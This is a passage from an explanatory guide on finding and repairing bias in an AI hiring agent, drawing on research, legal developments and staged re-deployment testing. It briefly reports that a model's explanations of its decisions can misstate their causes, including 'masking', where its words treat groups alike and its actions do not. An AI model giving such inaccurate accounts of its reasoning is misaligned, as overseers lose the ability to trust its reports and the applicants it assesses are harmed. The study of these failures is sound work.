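The shares also don't measure blame. The mix has an effect only because of how the agent treats career breaks or some other feature. If that treatment has no good justification, the employer, not the applicants, is responsible for those 2 points. Similarly, the blame for the memory's 5 points could lie with the recruiters who wrote the remarks, the engineers who let the agent store them or the manager who approved the design.

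Budhathoki and colleagues' own example has the same limit. They studied 30,718 US census records from 1994 to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. Nearly all of the difference came from the link between education and occupation, meaning that men and women with the same level of education did different jobs. The result does not show how much of the difference was due to discrimination, caring duties or choice of subject.

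The replay can still refine the look-back. In month 6, 280 fewer group B applicants advanced than would have at the launch rate. The launch memory would have advanced 27% of that month's group B applicants, so the later memory accounts for 240 of the 280. Whether the other 40 count as harm depends on whether the feature that became more common predicts job performance.

### When the agent predicts the wrong thing

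Replay compares versions of an agent, so it cannot expose a mistake that every version shares. The best-known example comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

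The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The software did not use race as an input.

At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

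The bias came from the outcome label. The hospital wanted to know who needed care, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Those predictions were accurate for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, so an audit that checked predictions only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest possible reasons including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

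To confirm the explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way and changed only the label:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs that this group accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

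Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group, with a modest loss in the ability to find expensive patients.

Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

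The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and researchers replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. A count of recorded conditions also only approximates need because it misses undiagnosed illnesses, but it came much closer than cost.

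Labels can also mislead when one group gets more scrutiny. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* (Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that directs cancer screening to places with high recorded rates of cancer. Communities that already get frequent screening record more cases, so the software sends them still more screening.

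The invented agent has a similar weak point because it looks for people who resemble successful staff. If "successful" means "rated highly by a manager", the agent may be predicting managers' preferences. The label has not changed since launch, so it probably did not cause the seven-point fall, but it could explain some of the original two-point gap.

### Bias that belongs to no single agent

Even if every agent passes a bias test on its own, bias can arise from how they work together. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested groups of three language models on two tasks: judging credit risk from German bank records and predicting whether an American earned over $50,000. The models gave their answers and reasons, read one another's and tried again, for up to five rounds. The researchers then compared accuracy and several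 kinds of error between men and women.

The clearest example comes from the income task. Alone, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had accuracy gaps between men and women of 10.9, 10.8 and 11.5 percentage points. When the three models worked together, the gap was 13.3 or 13.6 points, depending on how the discussion was structured. Another trio had a smaller gap together than any of its members had alone.

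Discussion usually narrowed the accuracy gap slightly compared with a member model's, by a median of 3% across 12 groups on the income task and 8% across eight groups on the credit task. In the worst 5% of comparisons, however, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. The tests were small. If about a third of the 488 people in the income task were women, as in the full dataset, four more wrong answers about women would widen the gap by about 2.5 points. The study therefore supports testing combinations separately, but it is weaker evidence of how often they cause harm.

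This shows another limit of Shapley shares. If two agents were each unbiased alone but created a five-point gap together, the method would assign 2.5 points to each. The fault would lie in the exchange between them, and replacing either agent might remove the gap.

### A persona in the instructions

Instructions often begin by giving an agent a role, and an apparently harmless role can affect its work. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2025), Cao, Sun and Yue gave three models 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession. The models then did household tasks in a simulated home, shopped online, played a card game, operated a computer and queried a database. None of these tasks related to the personas.

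The largest drop was 26.2 percentage points, from DeepSeek-V3's card-game score of 71.2% without a persona to 45.0% as someone from Africa. An Asian persona reduced its score to 47.8%, while a white persona raised it to 77.0%. For Qwen3-235B, by contrast, the white persona lowered the card-game score most among the race and origin personas, from 61.7% to 37.9%. Results on the computer and database tasks typically changed by only 2 to 5%.

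Part of the effect may come from having any persona at all, because the baseline had no role-setting text and all six race and origin personas lowered the card-game scores of both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. Comparing one persona with another is a fairer test of bias. Small differences also need cautious interpretation. The household scores move in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 tasks, so a four-point change may be a difference of two tasks.

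These personas described the agent itself, so the study shows only that an irrelevant line can change how well an agent works, not that a hiring agent with a persona would treat applicants unequally. Engineers can check such a line by replaying the same cases with the persona, with a different persona and with neutral text of similar length.

### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

If an engineer asks the agent why it rejected someone, the answer may not describe what influenced the decision. The model generates that answer by the same kind of process as the decision itself. The answer also covers only one applicant, so it doesn't show whether the agent applied the same standard to others. "Too little recent experience" could be accurate for every rejected applicant in group B even if the agent overlooked the same weakness in group A.

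An explanation can be true and still miss the cause. The hospital software did not use race, but saying so would not have revealed the problem with costs. A model can also recognise bias without resisting it, as the earlier experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1's memory showed. Morla and colleagues describe a model as "masking" when its words treat groups alike but its actions do not. They predicted masking, but the models they tested did not show it in the way they expected.

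An agent's explanations are still useful as leads. If an explanation mentions a career break, engineers can replay the application many times without the break. If the applicant's chance of advancing stays the same, the break was not the reason in that case. Engineers should never close an incident because the agent's explanation denies any bias.

### When to act on a partial diagnosis

Investigators may never find a complete explanation. Each extra month they spend looking for one means another 736 hours of reading for the hypothetical employer's reviewers, and applicants wait longer for answers.

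Zhang and colleagues illustrate the case for acting on one confirmed cause. They trained a model to predict deaths among intensive-care patients in the American Midwest, then tested it on patients in the South. They had deliberately removed many older patients from the training data, and their method attributed 29.5% of the rise in prediction error to age. Training a new model with more older patients reduced the rise by 36.6%, which was better than retraining on the combined data or only on the 250 available Southern patients. Other causes remained, which the team could address next. This was a simulation with a partly planted fault, so causes may be harder to separate in real cases.

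The invented team can reasonably stop looking for the main cause when three conditions hold:

1. Changing one component closes most of the gap, by clearly more than the noise floor, on cases the team did not use to find it.
2. The proposed repair would work under each explanation that is still plausible.
3. The remaining gap is within the agreed limit, or the agent will stay restricted until it is.

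Restoring the launch memory meets the first condition if fresh cases confirm the rise from 21% to 27%. It also meets the second, because it removes both the recruiters' remarks and the agent's own notes, whichever caused the harm. The remaining gap would be three points. The employer opens an incident for any gap above that, so a small error in the estimate could mean the true gap exceeds the limit. The team can start repairing the memory now but should keep human approval for rejections while it investigates the applicant mix and the original two-point gap.

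If no component accounts for much of the gap, the employer should set a date for deciding whether to keep the agent. Until then, the agent should stay restricted, and the team should record which explanations it has ruled out and the smallest effect each test could have detected.

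## Correcting the system

Engineers can correct a gap by changing whatever produces the different treatment, such as prejudiced remarks in an agent's memory. They can also leave the cause in place and adjust the results to offset its effect, for instance by accepting lower scores from the disadvantaged group.

The invented employer could do either. If it lowered group B's threshold until 28% of the group's month-6 applicants advanced, it would restore 280 advances a month within hours. But the agent would go on storing remarks. If group B's rate kept falling by 1.5 percentage points a month, it would reach 23.5% after three months, or 0.78 times group A's rate, and the employer would have to lower the threshold again. The extra places would also go to the group B applicants whom the biased agent had ranked just below the old threshold, so anyone the remarks had pushed far down the ranking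 would still miss out.

Repairing the memory should bring group B's rate to 27%, according to the engineers' replay of month-6 applications. Group B would then receive 240 more advances a month than in month 6. This is slightly fewer than the lower threshold would add, but the advances would go to people the remarks had harmed. The remaining three-point gap has other causes, which need separate repairs.

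Besides restoring the launch memory, the employer has to change what the agent may store. If recruiters keep writing the same remarks and the agent keeps storing them, the decline will start again.

Offsetting is still appropriate when the employer can't control the cause, or when removing the cause will take months and people would otherwise keep losing out. It then needs an end date and frequent checks, because the cause can keep growing while the offset is in place.

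### A correction for each cause

The times below are rough estimates for the invented employer and leave out the testing that should follow.

| Cause | Correction | Steps | Time | Side effects | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing | Change the label or objective | Choose a better measure, such as a work sample; rebuild the examples of success from it | 2–6 months | The new measure has errors of its own, and old and new scores are no longer comparable | People with equal scores still differ by group on an independent measure |
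| Records are wrong or missing for one group | Repair the data | Find the fault, correct the records, reload every copy | 1–4 weeks | Old copies may survive in memory or summaries | New records still contain more errors for one group |
| The model no longer fits the applicants | Retrain | Collect recent data, including some on rejected people; train; compare groups | 1–3 months | The model can learn from earlier biased decisions | Average accuracy improves but the gap does not |
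| A line in the instructions | Edit the instructions | Remove the line; replay past cases | Hours to days | Other behaviour may change | The gap returns when the input contains realistic detail |
| Stored remarks or notes | Clean or tag the memory | Copy it; remove or tag entries; block new ones of the same kind | 1–2 weeks | The agent loses some useful notes | The gap grows as new entries accumulate |
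| A faulty tool | Replace the tool | Compare its output with the original documents; switch; replay cases | Days to weeks | The new tool makes different mistakes | Equivalent CVs still reach the agent with different facts |
| Unknown, or outside the employer's control | Adjust thresholds | Choose a fairness measure; set thresholds on unseen cases | Hours to days | Less accuracy, and possibly unlawful treatment by group | The gap reopens, or another measure gets worse |
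| The agent makes a judgement it cannot make reliably | Redesign the task | Let the agent check licences, say, and have recruiters judge experience | 1–2 months | More work for people, who have biases too | The gap moves to the recruiters' stage |
| No correction works, or the agent's benefit does not justify the harm | Withdraw the agent | Switch it off; hand over the work; keep the records | Minutes to stop, months to replace | Slower decisions and higher costs | Another system still uses its notes or scores |

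If a system was trained to predict the wrong thing, like the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness, engineers need to replace the label, even if everything else works well. Tagging an entry is less drastic than deleting it because the agent can still read it, but in tests tagging only slowed the growth of bias. Engineers should make one change at a time and keep the previous version, so that they can tell which change worked and undo any that did harm.

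### Retraining for a changing mix of applicants

Retraining has a mixed record, since routine updates to the surgical models closed some gaps between groups and left others open. A newer approach trains a model to stay fair when the sizes of the groups change. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, call a model fair if its overall selection rate would not depend on how many applicants come from each group. If group B makes up a share π of the applicants, and r_A and r_B are the groups' selection rates:

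overall rate = r_A + π(r_B − r_A)

At the month-6 rates of 30% and 21%, the hypothetical agent advances 26.4% of all applicants when 40% of them belong to group B, and would advance 24.6% if 60% did. Going from no group B applicants to only group B applicants would lower the overall rate by nine points, the gap between the groups. If both groups advanced at the same rate, the mix of applicants would not affect the overall rate.

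To build such a model, the researchers train several versions on data reweighted to represent different mixes, then look for the blend that balances accuracy against stability. Training requires group labels, but the finished model can make decisions without them. The method did well on standard benchmark datasets.

Its guarantee assumes that the mix of people within each group stays the same as the groups grow or shrink. The guarantee would still apply to the hypothetical employer if a campaign doubled the number of B applicants, but not if a larger share of those applicants had career breaks.

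### Instructions against bias

The easiest correction is to tell the agent not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how well this works. They gave language models 111 real CVs from information technology, with the names changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The models had to decide whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

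In a simple version of the task, the instructions against bias worked. Four open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect and change, showed gaps between Black and white candidates of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

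Asking those three commercial systems to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. An engineer could therefore remove the gap by changing the prompt, only for it to return when a manager later adds a sentence about high standards.

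The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing them, but removing it made little difference. AgentFairBench later found small effects in a similar direction, and candidates whose names suggested white men scored lowest. An employer that expects bias only against minorities could easily make this kind of bias worse by adding a stronger instruction.

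### Changing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. While a model reads a text, it represents each piece of it as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers changed these in four steps:

1. Run the model on made-up cases that signal different races or genders, and average the activations for each group.
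2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction, u, along which the model's representation of race or gender varies.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. During real decisions, move every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far v lies along the direction. Suppose texts about white applicants average 3 on this measure and texts about Black applicants average −1. The midpoint is 1, so the edit sets the value to 1 for every applicant and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer of the model.

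The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the CVs contained no names but mentioned a college. Without the edit, the models favoured people linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the directions using entirely different text, which suggests that the edit changed something general in the models.

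The models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

An employer can edit activations only if it runs the model itself, so it can't use this method on a closed model it rents. The study covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women. It left out detailed job descriptions, and the models had no memory in which remarks could accumulate. The edit removes only what the model infers about group membership. If the invented agent marks down everyone with a career break, and more B applicants have one, the gap would probably remain after the edit.

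### When adjusting thresholds helps

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, published in September 2026, tests a common way of adjusting a model's output. A tool called ThresholdOptimizer sets a separate threshold for each group and leaves the model itself unchanged. The study applied it in eight evaluations, including reoffending, income, lending, health care and education, with two or three models in each. This table shows what happened when the tool tried to equalise selection rates:

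| Gap before the correction | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20 points | 14 | Narrowed in 9 |
| About 7 to 9 points | 3 | Narrowed in 2 |
| Under 5 points | 4 | Widened in 3 |

The invented agent's nine-point gap falls in the middle row, where the evidence is thin because it comes from three models trained on a single dataset. After the memory repair, the remaining three-point gap would fall in the bottom row, where the correction usually did harm. The harm was small. The largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, and two of the three cases compared types of business instead of groups of people. Still, the correction offers little benefit to an employer with a small gap and could widen it.

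Two ordinary mistakes explain the five failures among the large gaps. In four, the result depended on tiny groups. The reoffending test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so one or two decisions could determine the gap. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 records raised the number of successes from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14. The fifth failure was a model of students' grades that had almost memorised its training records. The tool chose its thresholds on those same records, and the gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. With thresholds chosen on records the model had not seen, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

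A correction can also equalise groups by treating everyone worse. One lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought that ratio to 0.97, but the corrected model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4%. Only 20% actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone flagged would have turned away far more people, rich and poor. The correction may not be the only cause, because the tool also changed the goal from overall accuracy to balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to defaulters and non-defaulters. The study did not separate the two effects.

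The tool can equalise error rates instead of selection rates, which narrowed the gap in error rates for 15 of the 21 models and widened it for the other six. The choice matters because one gap can shrink much more than the other. For one model of students' grades, equalising error rates cut the error-rate gap by 64%, while equalising selection rates cut the selection-rate gap by only 9%.

The loss of accuracy also varied by model. On law school data, the gap in selection rates shrank by at least 96% for all three models, but two of them became about 15 percentage points less accurate, while the third lost only one point. Two of the eight evaluations used this dataset, so the evidence is somewhat narrower than it looks.

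An agent that outputs only "advance" or "reject" has no score to adjust. Engineers would have to prompt it for a score, or run each application many times and use the share of "advance" results as the score.

### Correcting the records from a feedback loop

If an agent's own decisions have skewed its data, repairing the agent without repairing the data may let the bias return. In the urn model of police patrols, each crime an officer finds adds a ball of that district's colour, and the colour of a ball drawn from the urn determines where the officer goes next. Ensign and colleagues propose drawing another ball after an officer finds a crime, and adding a ball for that crime only if its colour differs from the one just drawn.

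Suppose the urn is 90% black and visits find crime 10% of the time in the red district and 11% in the black one. The chances of adding each colour on a given day are:

- Black: 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.0099
- Red: 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.0090

With the correction, 52.4% of the balls added would be black, which matches the district's true share of crime. Without it, the figure would be 90.8%. The correction works because it discards 90% of the records from a district that gets 90% of the visits, and only 10% from the other district. It should apply only to crimes officers find, not to those residents report.

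The researchers also tested this method on PredPol, a commercial policing program, using crime records from Oakland. They filtered only the program's input, which makes the method practical for software whose internals a customer cannot access. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected program's patrol shares varied widely and missed the correct level. With the correction, the shares stayed around the correct level, though they were still noisy.

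If officers record minor offences more readily in one district, the filter leaves that bias in place.

An employer can instead keep all its records and weight them, as analysts can when some hospital patients receive no follow-up. An applicant who advanced with a 20% chance of doing so would count five times. Engineers can estimate these chances by running each application through the system repeatedly. But weighting can't account for a kind of applicant who never advances, because there are no records to weight. The employer has to advance a few of these applicants to learn how they would perform.

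### Exploring cases the agent would reject

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared two ways for an algorithm to choose people for first interviews. They used applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. A standard algorithm picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty:

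score = predicted chance + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 30% and a bonus of 5 points, while another has 25% and a bonus of 15 because the algorithm has little data on similar people. The standard algorithm picks the first applicant, but the exploring one adds the bonus and picks the second, who scores 40 against 35. The interview result then enters the data, and the bonus for people like the second applicant shrinks. If they do badly, the algorithm stops choosing them.

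| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms found more suitable people than the recruiters did, but the standard one more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected. Even with race, ethnicity and gender hidden, the exploring algorithm chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. It chose more Asian and fewer white applicants than the version that had access to those characteristics.

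These results come from past records rather than a live trial. The company did not interview many of the applicants the algorithms chose, so the researchers estimated their chances from similar applicants who did get interviews. These estimates could be wrong if recruiters had spotted something that wasn't in the data. However, the company assigned CVs to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters had no special insight.

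Whether a candidate was hired also reflects the interviewers' judgement, which may be biased. The researchers had data on performance ratings and promotions for a small number of employees, and these agreed better with the algorithms' scores than with those of a model that imitated the recruiters.

### Who pays for exploration

At the estimated rates, the company would need about 313 interviews to make 100 hires with the standard algorithm and 370 with the exploring one. The employer pays for the roughly 57 extra interviews and gets better information in return. The company's existing practice of relying on recruiters' choices would take 1,000 interviews, far more than the exploring algorithm.

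Exploration can also harm applicants. If the number of interviews is fixed, every explored applicant displaces someone with a higher predicted chance, who will never know why they missed out. The explored applicants are more likely to spend a day interviewing for a job they won't get. In other fields the harm can be much greater. A lender that explores by approving risky loans leaves some borrowers with debt and damaged credit scores, and a tax authority that explores has to audit honest people. Most of the benefit goes to later applicants, who will be assessed by a system with better data.

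The hypothetical employer could bear most of the burden itself by adding interviews instead of reallocating existing ones, and by paying for travel. A random 2% of the people the agent would reject comes to about 84 from group A and 63 from group B each month. Interviewing them for an hour each would take about 147 hours. Interviewers should not know which candidates the agent would have rejected, since people tend to follow such recommendations.

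Unlike the uncertainty bonus, random selection gives everyone the agent would reject a known 2% chance of being selected, so analysts can count each result 50 times and estimate how many good applicants the agent is missing. The uncertainty bonus helps the agent learn faster about unfamiliar kinds of applicants, but it may never test those for whom the algorithm's predictions are wrong but made with high confidence.

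### Legal limits in the United States

US law restricts corrections that take account of group membership, and the lower threshold for group B is probably the riskiest option for an American employer. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and it can be unlawful even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court could well treat an agent's score as such a test.

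Fixing the agent for future applicants is easier to defend legally than changing past results by group. This follows from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than others. The Court held that the city needed a strong basis in evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. It also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

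Federal agencies have turned away from disparate-impact claims, which challenge neutral practices that have unequal effects. An executive order in April 2025 led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion went further. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The person complaining must prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

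That month the commission also voted to rescind 1979 guidelines that had protected some employers' race- and sex-conscious measures (EEOC, 2026). Employers can no longer defend such measures by saying that they relied on the guidelines in good faith (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). The 1979 and 1987 Supreme Court decisions that allowed limited voluntary measures still stand, but an employer relying on them now would do so without the agency's support. The EEOC's enforcement plan puts disparate treatment first, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*.

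On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR (*Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026) that using such data becomes unlawful if it motivates a decision "in whole or in part". The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, replied that "Erasing data won't erase discrimination." Under Lucas's view, an employer could still measure a gap, but it could face a challenge if it picks a repair solely because it helps group B.

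Ignoring a gap is still risky. The Justice Department's opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end claims by private individuals or under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. A growing number of states and cities require bias audits of hiring tools or actively enforce their own disparate-impact rules, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026, for example, covers AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants, whatever the employer intended. A company that hires in several states effectively has to meet the strictest state's standard.

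The article also advises employers to keep collecting workforce data, to have lawyers direct the analysis so that it stays confidential where possible, and to retain evidence that their selection methods predict job performance. If a rejected applicant sues, that evidence may be the employer's best defence.

The safest correction under both kinds of claim is to remove an unjustified obstacle for everyone. Deleting prejudiced remarks from the agent's memory does this without changing any applicant's threshold or using anyone's group membership. Methods that use group labels only in training, or that edit a model's activations in the same way for every applicant, carry an intermediate legal risk. Their legal position is unsettled, so the employer should take legal advice before using them.

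### Sensitive data in the European Union

European employers have trouble even getting the data, because EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not on that list, so checking for bias by age or sex is easier.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act creates an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. They may use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on several conditions:

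- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse, protects the data with strong security and controls who can see them.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The exception lets a provider find and repair bias, but it does not authorise the system to favour or reject an applicant because of their ethnicity. It applies to providers, so an employer that only uses someone else's agent may have to rely on the supplier. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. It also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. An employer should confirm which text is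 in force before collecting any data.

### A repair plan for the invented employer

If the employer operates in the United States, it could reasonably reject the lower threshold and make these changes, all of which apply equally to both groups:

1. Restore the launch memory, add back useful facts about the jobs, and stop the agent from storing recruiters' opinions of applicants or its own notes about them.
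2. Compare the performance of current staff with and without career breaks. If breaks predict nothing, have the summarising agent report total experience without dates. An instruction to ignore breaks would be quicker but, on Karvonen and Marks's evidence, less dependable.
3. Give current staff a work sample and compare the results with their managers' ratings. If the ratings understate group B's work, choose new profiles of successful staff using the work sample. This could reduce the original two-point gap.
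4. Interview a random 2% of the applicants the agent would reject, so that later updates do not learn only from people it already favours.

The memory repair could be ready within two weeks, while the work sample may take months. Recruiters should keep deciding on rejections in the meantime.

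## Testing the correction and restoring autonomy

The repaired hiring agent should show only a small gap on its first day, but the original's gap also started small, at two points, and grew to nine by month 6. A test of the repair therefore has to show that the gap is small now and stays small as the agent stores new memories. The employer can return work to the agent in stages, each covering more applicants, and stop at the first sign of a problem.

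### Five stages

For agents that maintain computer services, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends replaying past cases, then running the agent on live cases without letting it change anything, then giving it a small share of real work. The invented employer could adapt that order as follows.

| Stage | What happens | What must be true before it starts | Who signs |
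|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The repaired agent decides past applications, including those the fault affected | Engineers have frozen the version, and the employer has written down the limits it must meet | A reviewer who did not build the agent |
| Matched-set tests | The agent decides new profiles that differ only in name, or only in a career break | The gap closes in the replay and stays closed as memory builds up | The analyst who monitors selection rates |
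| Shadow mode | Recruiters decide every application, and the agent records its own choice where they cannot see it | No consistent group difference exceeds the noise floor | The review lead, with legal counsel |
| Small live share | The agent rejects people without approval for a random 5% of vacancies | Shadow decisions show that the gap is below the limit | Legal counsel and the independent reviewer |
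| Wider use | The share rises to 25%, then to all vacancies | Live decisions match the shadow results, and no serious complaint is open | A senior executive, on the reviewer's advice |

The replay should also repeat the two-copy test for feedback loops over months 1 to 6, this time including recruiters' original remarks and applying the new storage rule in the copy that stores memories. If the two copies increasingly behave differently, the rule is still letting harmful material into memory. The test needs to cover several months because an agent with a freshly restored memory could pass a one-day test even if the rule did not work.

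*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends freezing a version of the agent before drawing the cases used to test it. Once engineers adjust the agent in response to a result, those cases are no longer fresh, so the adjusted version needs new ones. Lonkar has not tried the proposed design on a real agent.

Hospitals have the most experience with shadow mode, often called a silent trial there. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random affected infant above a random unaffected one, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further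 silent datasets.

Silent trials vary widely, and there are no formal guidelines for them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025, few of which checked the model's outputs against patients' actual conditions. But hospitals have people outside the project who can refuse permission. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes an ethics board review that requires bias checks across subgroups. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hospital governance teams approved the shadow run, and its results went into a formal safety case.

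Testing on a small share of live traffic suits faults that show up quickly. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) starts new versions on 1 to 5% of traffic, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests monitoring 5 to 10% for 24 to 48 hours. At the invented employer, 5% of applications over two days is about 33 people, which might be enough to reveal a broken tool but is too few to detect a three-point gap. Evidence about the gap has to come from shadow mode, where the agent assesses all 10,000 applicants a month.

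### Why "not significant" does not mean fixed

After the memory repair, the agent advances 30% of group A and 27% of group B. The 95% range for the gap after one month is:

3 ± 1.96 × √[(30 × 70 ÷ 6,000) + (27 × 73 ÷ 4,000)] = 3 ± 1.8 points

The true gap could plausibly be from 1.2 to 4.8 points. Three months of data narrow the range to 2.0 to 4.0 points.

An ordinary significance test checks only whether the range includes zero. Suppose the employer judged the repair on the live share alone, with 300 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. The same three-point gap would then have a range from −5 to 11 points. The result would not be significant, even though the range includes the nine-point gap that the team set out to fix. If the employer treated a non-significant result as evidence of fairness, it could pass almost any agent by testing it on few enough people.

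Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, use equivalence testing instead, a method that drug regulators adopted to check that two medicines work alike. It starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerated maximum, and the system passes only if the data rule that out. There are three verdicts:

- Pass: the whole range lies within the tolerated gap.
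- Fail: the whole range lies outside it.
- Insufficient information: the range crosses the limit.

With a 5% risk of wrongly passing an agent, the method uses a 90% range, which is slightly narrower than the ranges above.

| Largest tolerated gap | After one month (1.5 to 4.5 points) | After three months (2.1 to 3.9 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
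| 4 points | Insufficient information | Pass |
| 5 points | Pass | Pass |

The choice of limit affects whether the agent passes, so the employer has to set it before seeing the data. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest that auditors may base the limit on the unfairness that existed before the system, which here would be the recruiters' own gap. The invented employer already treats a gap above three points as an incident, so a looser limit for returning the agent to work would be hard to defend. But an agent whose true gap is exactly three points has only a 5% chance of passing at that limit, however much data the employer collects, so the memory repair alone is not enough to restore full autonomy.

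Further repairs would also make the test quicker. Write g for the true gap and r for group B's selection rate, both as fractions. Adapting the formula from Singh and colleagues, the number of applications that gives an 80% chance of passing is:

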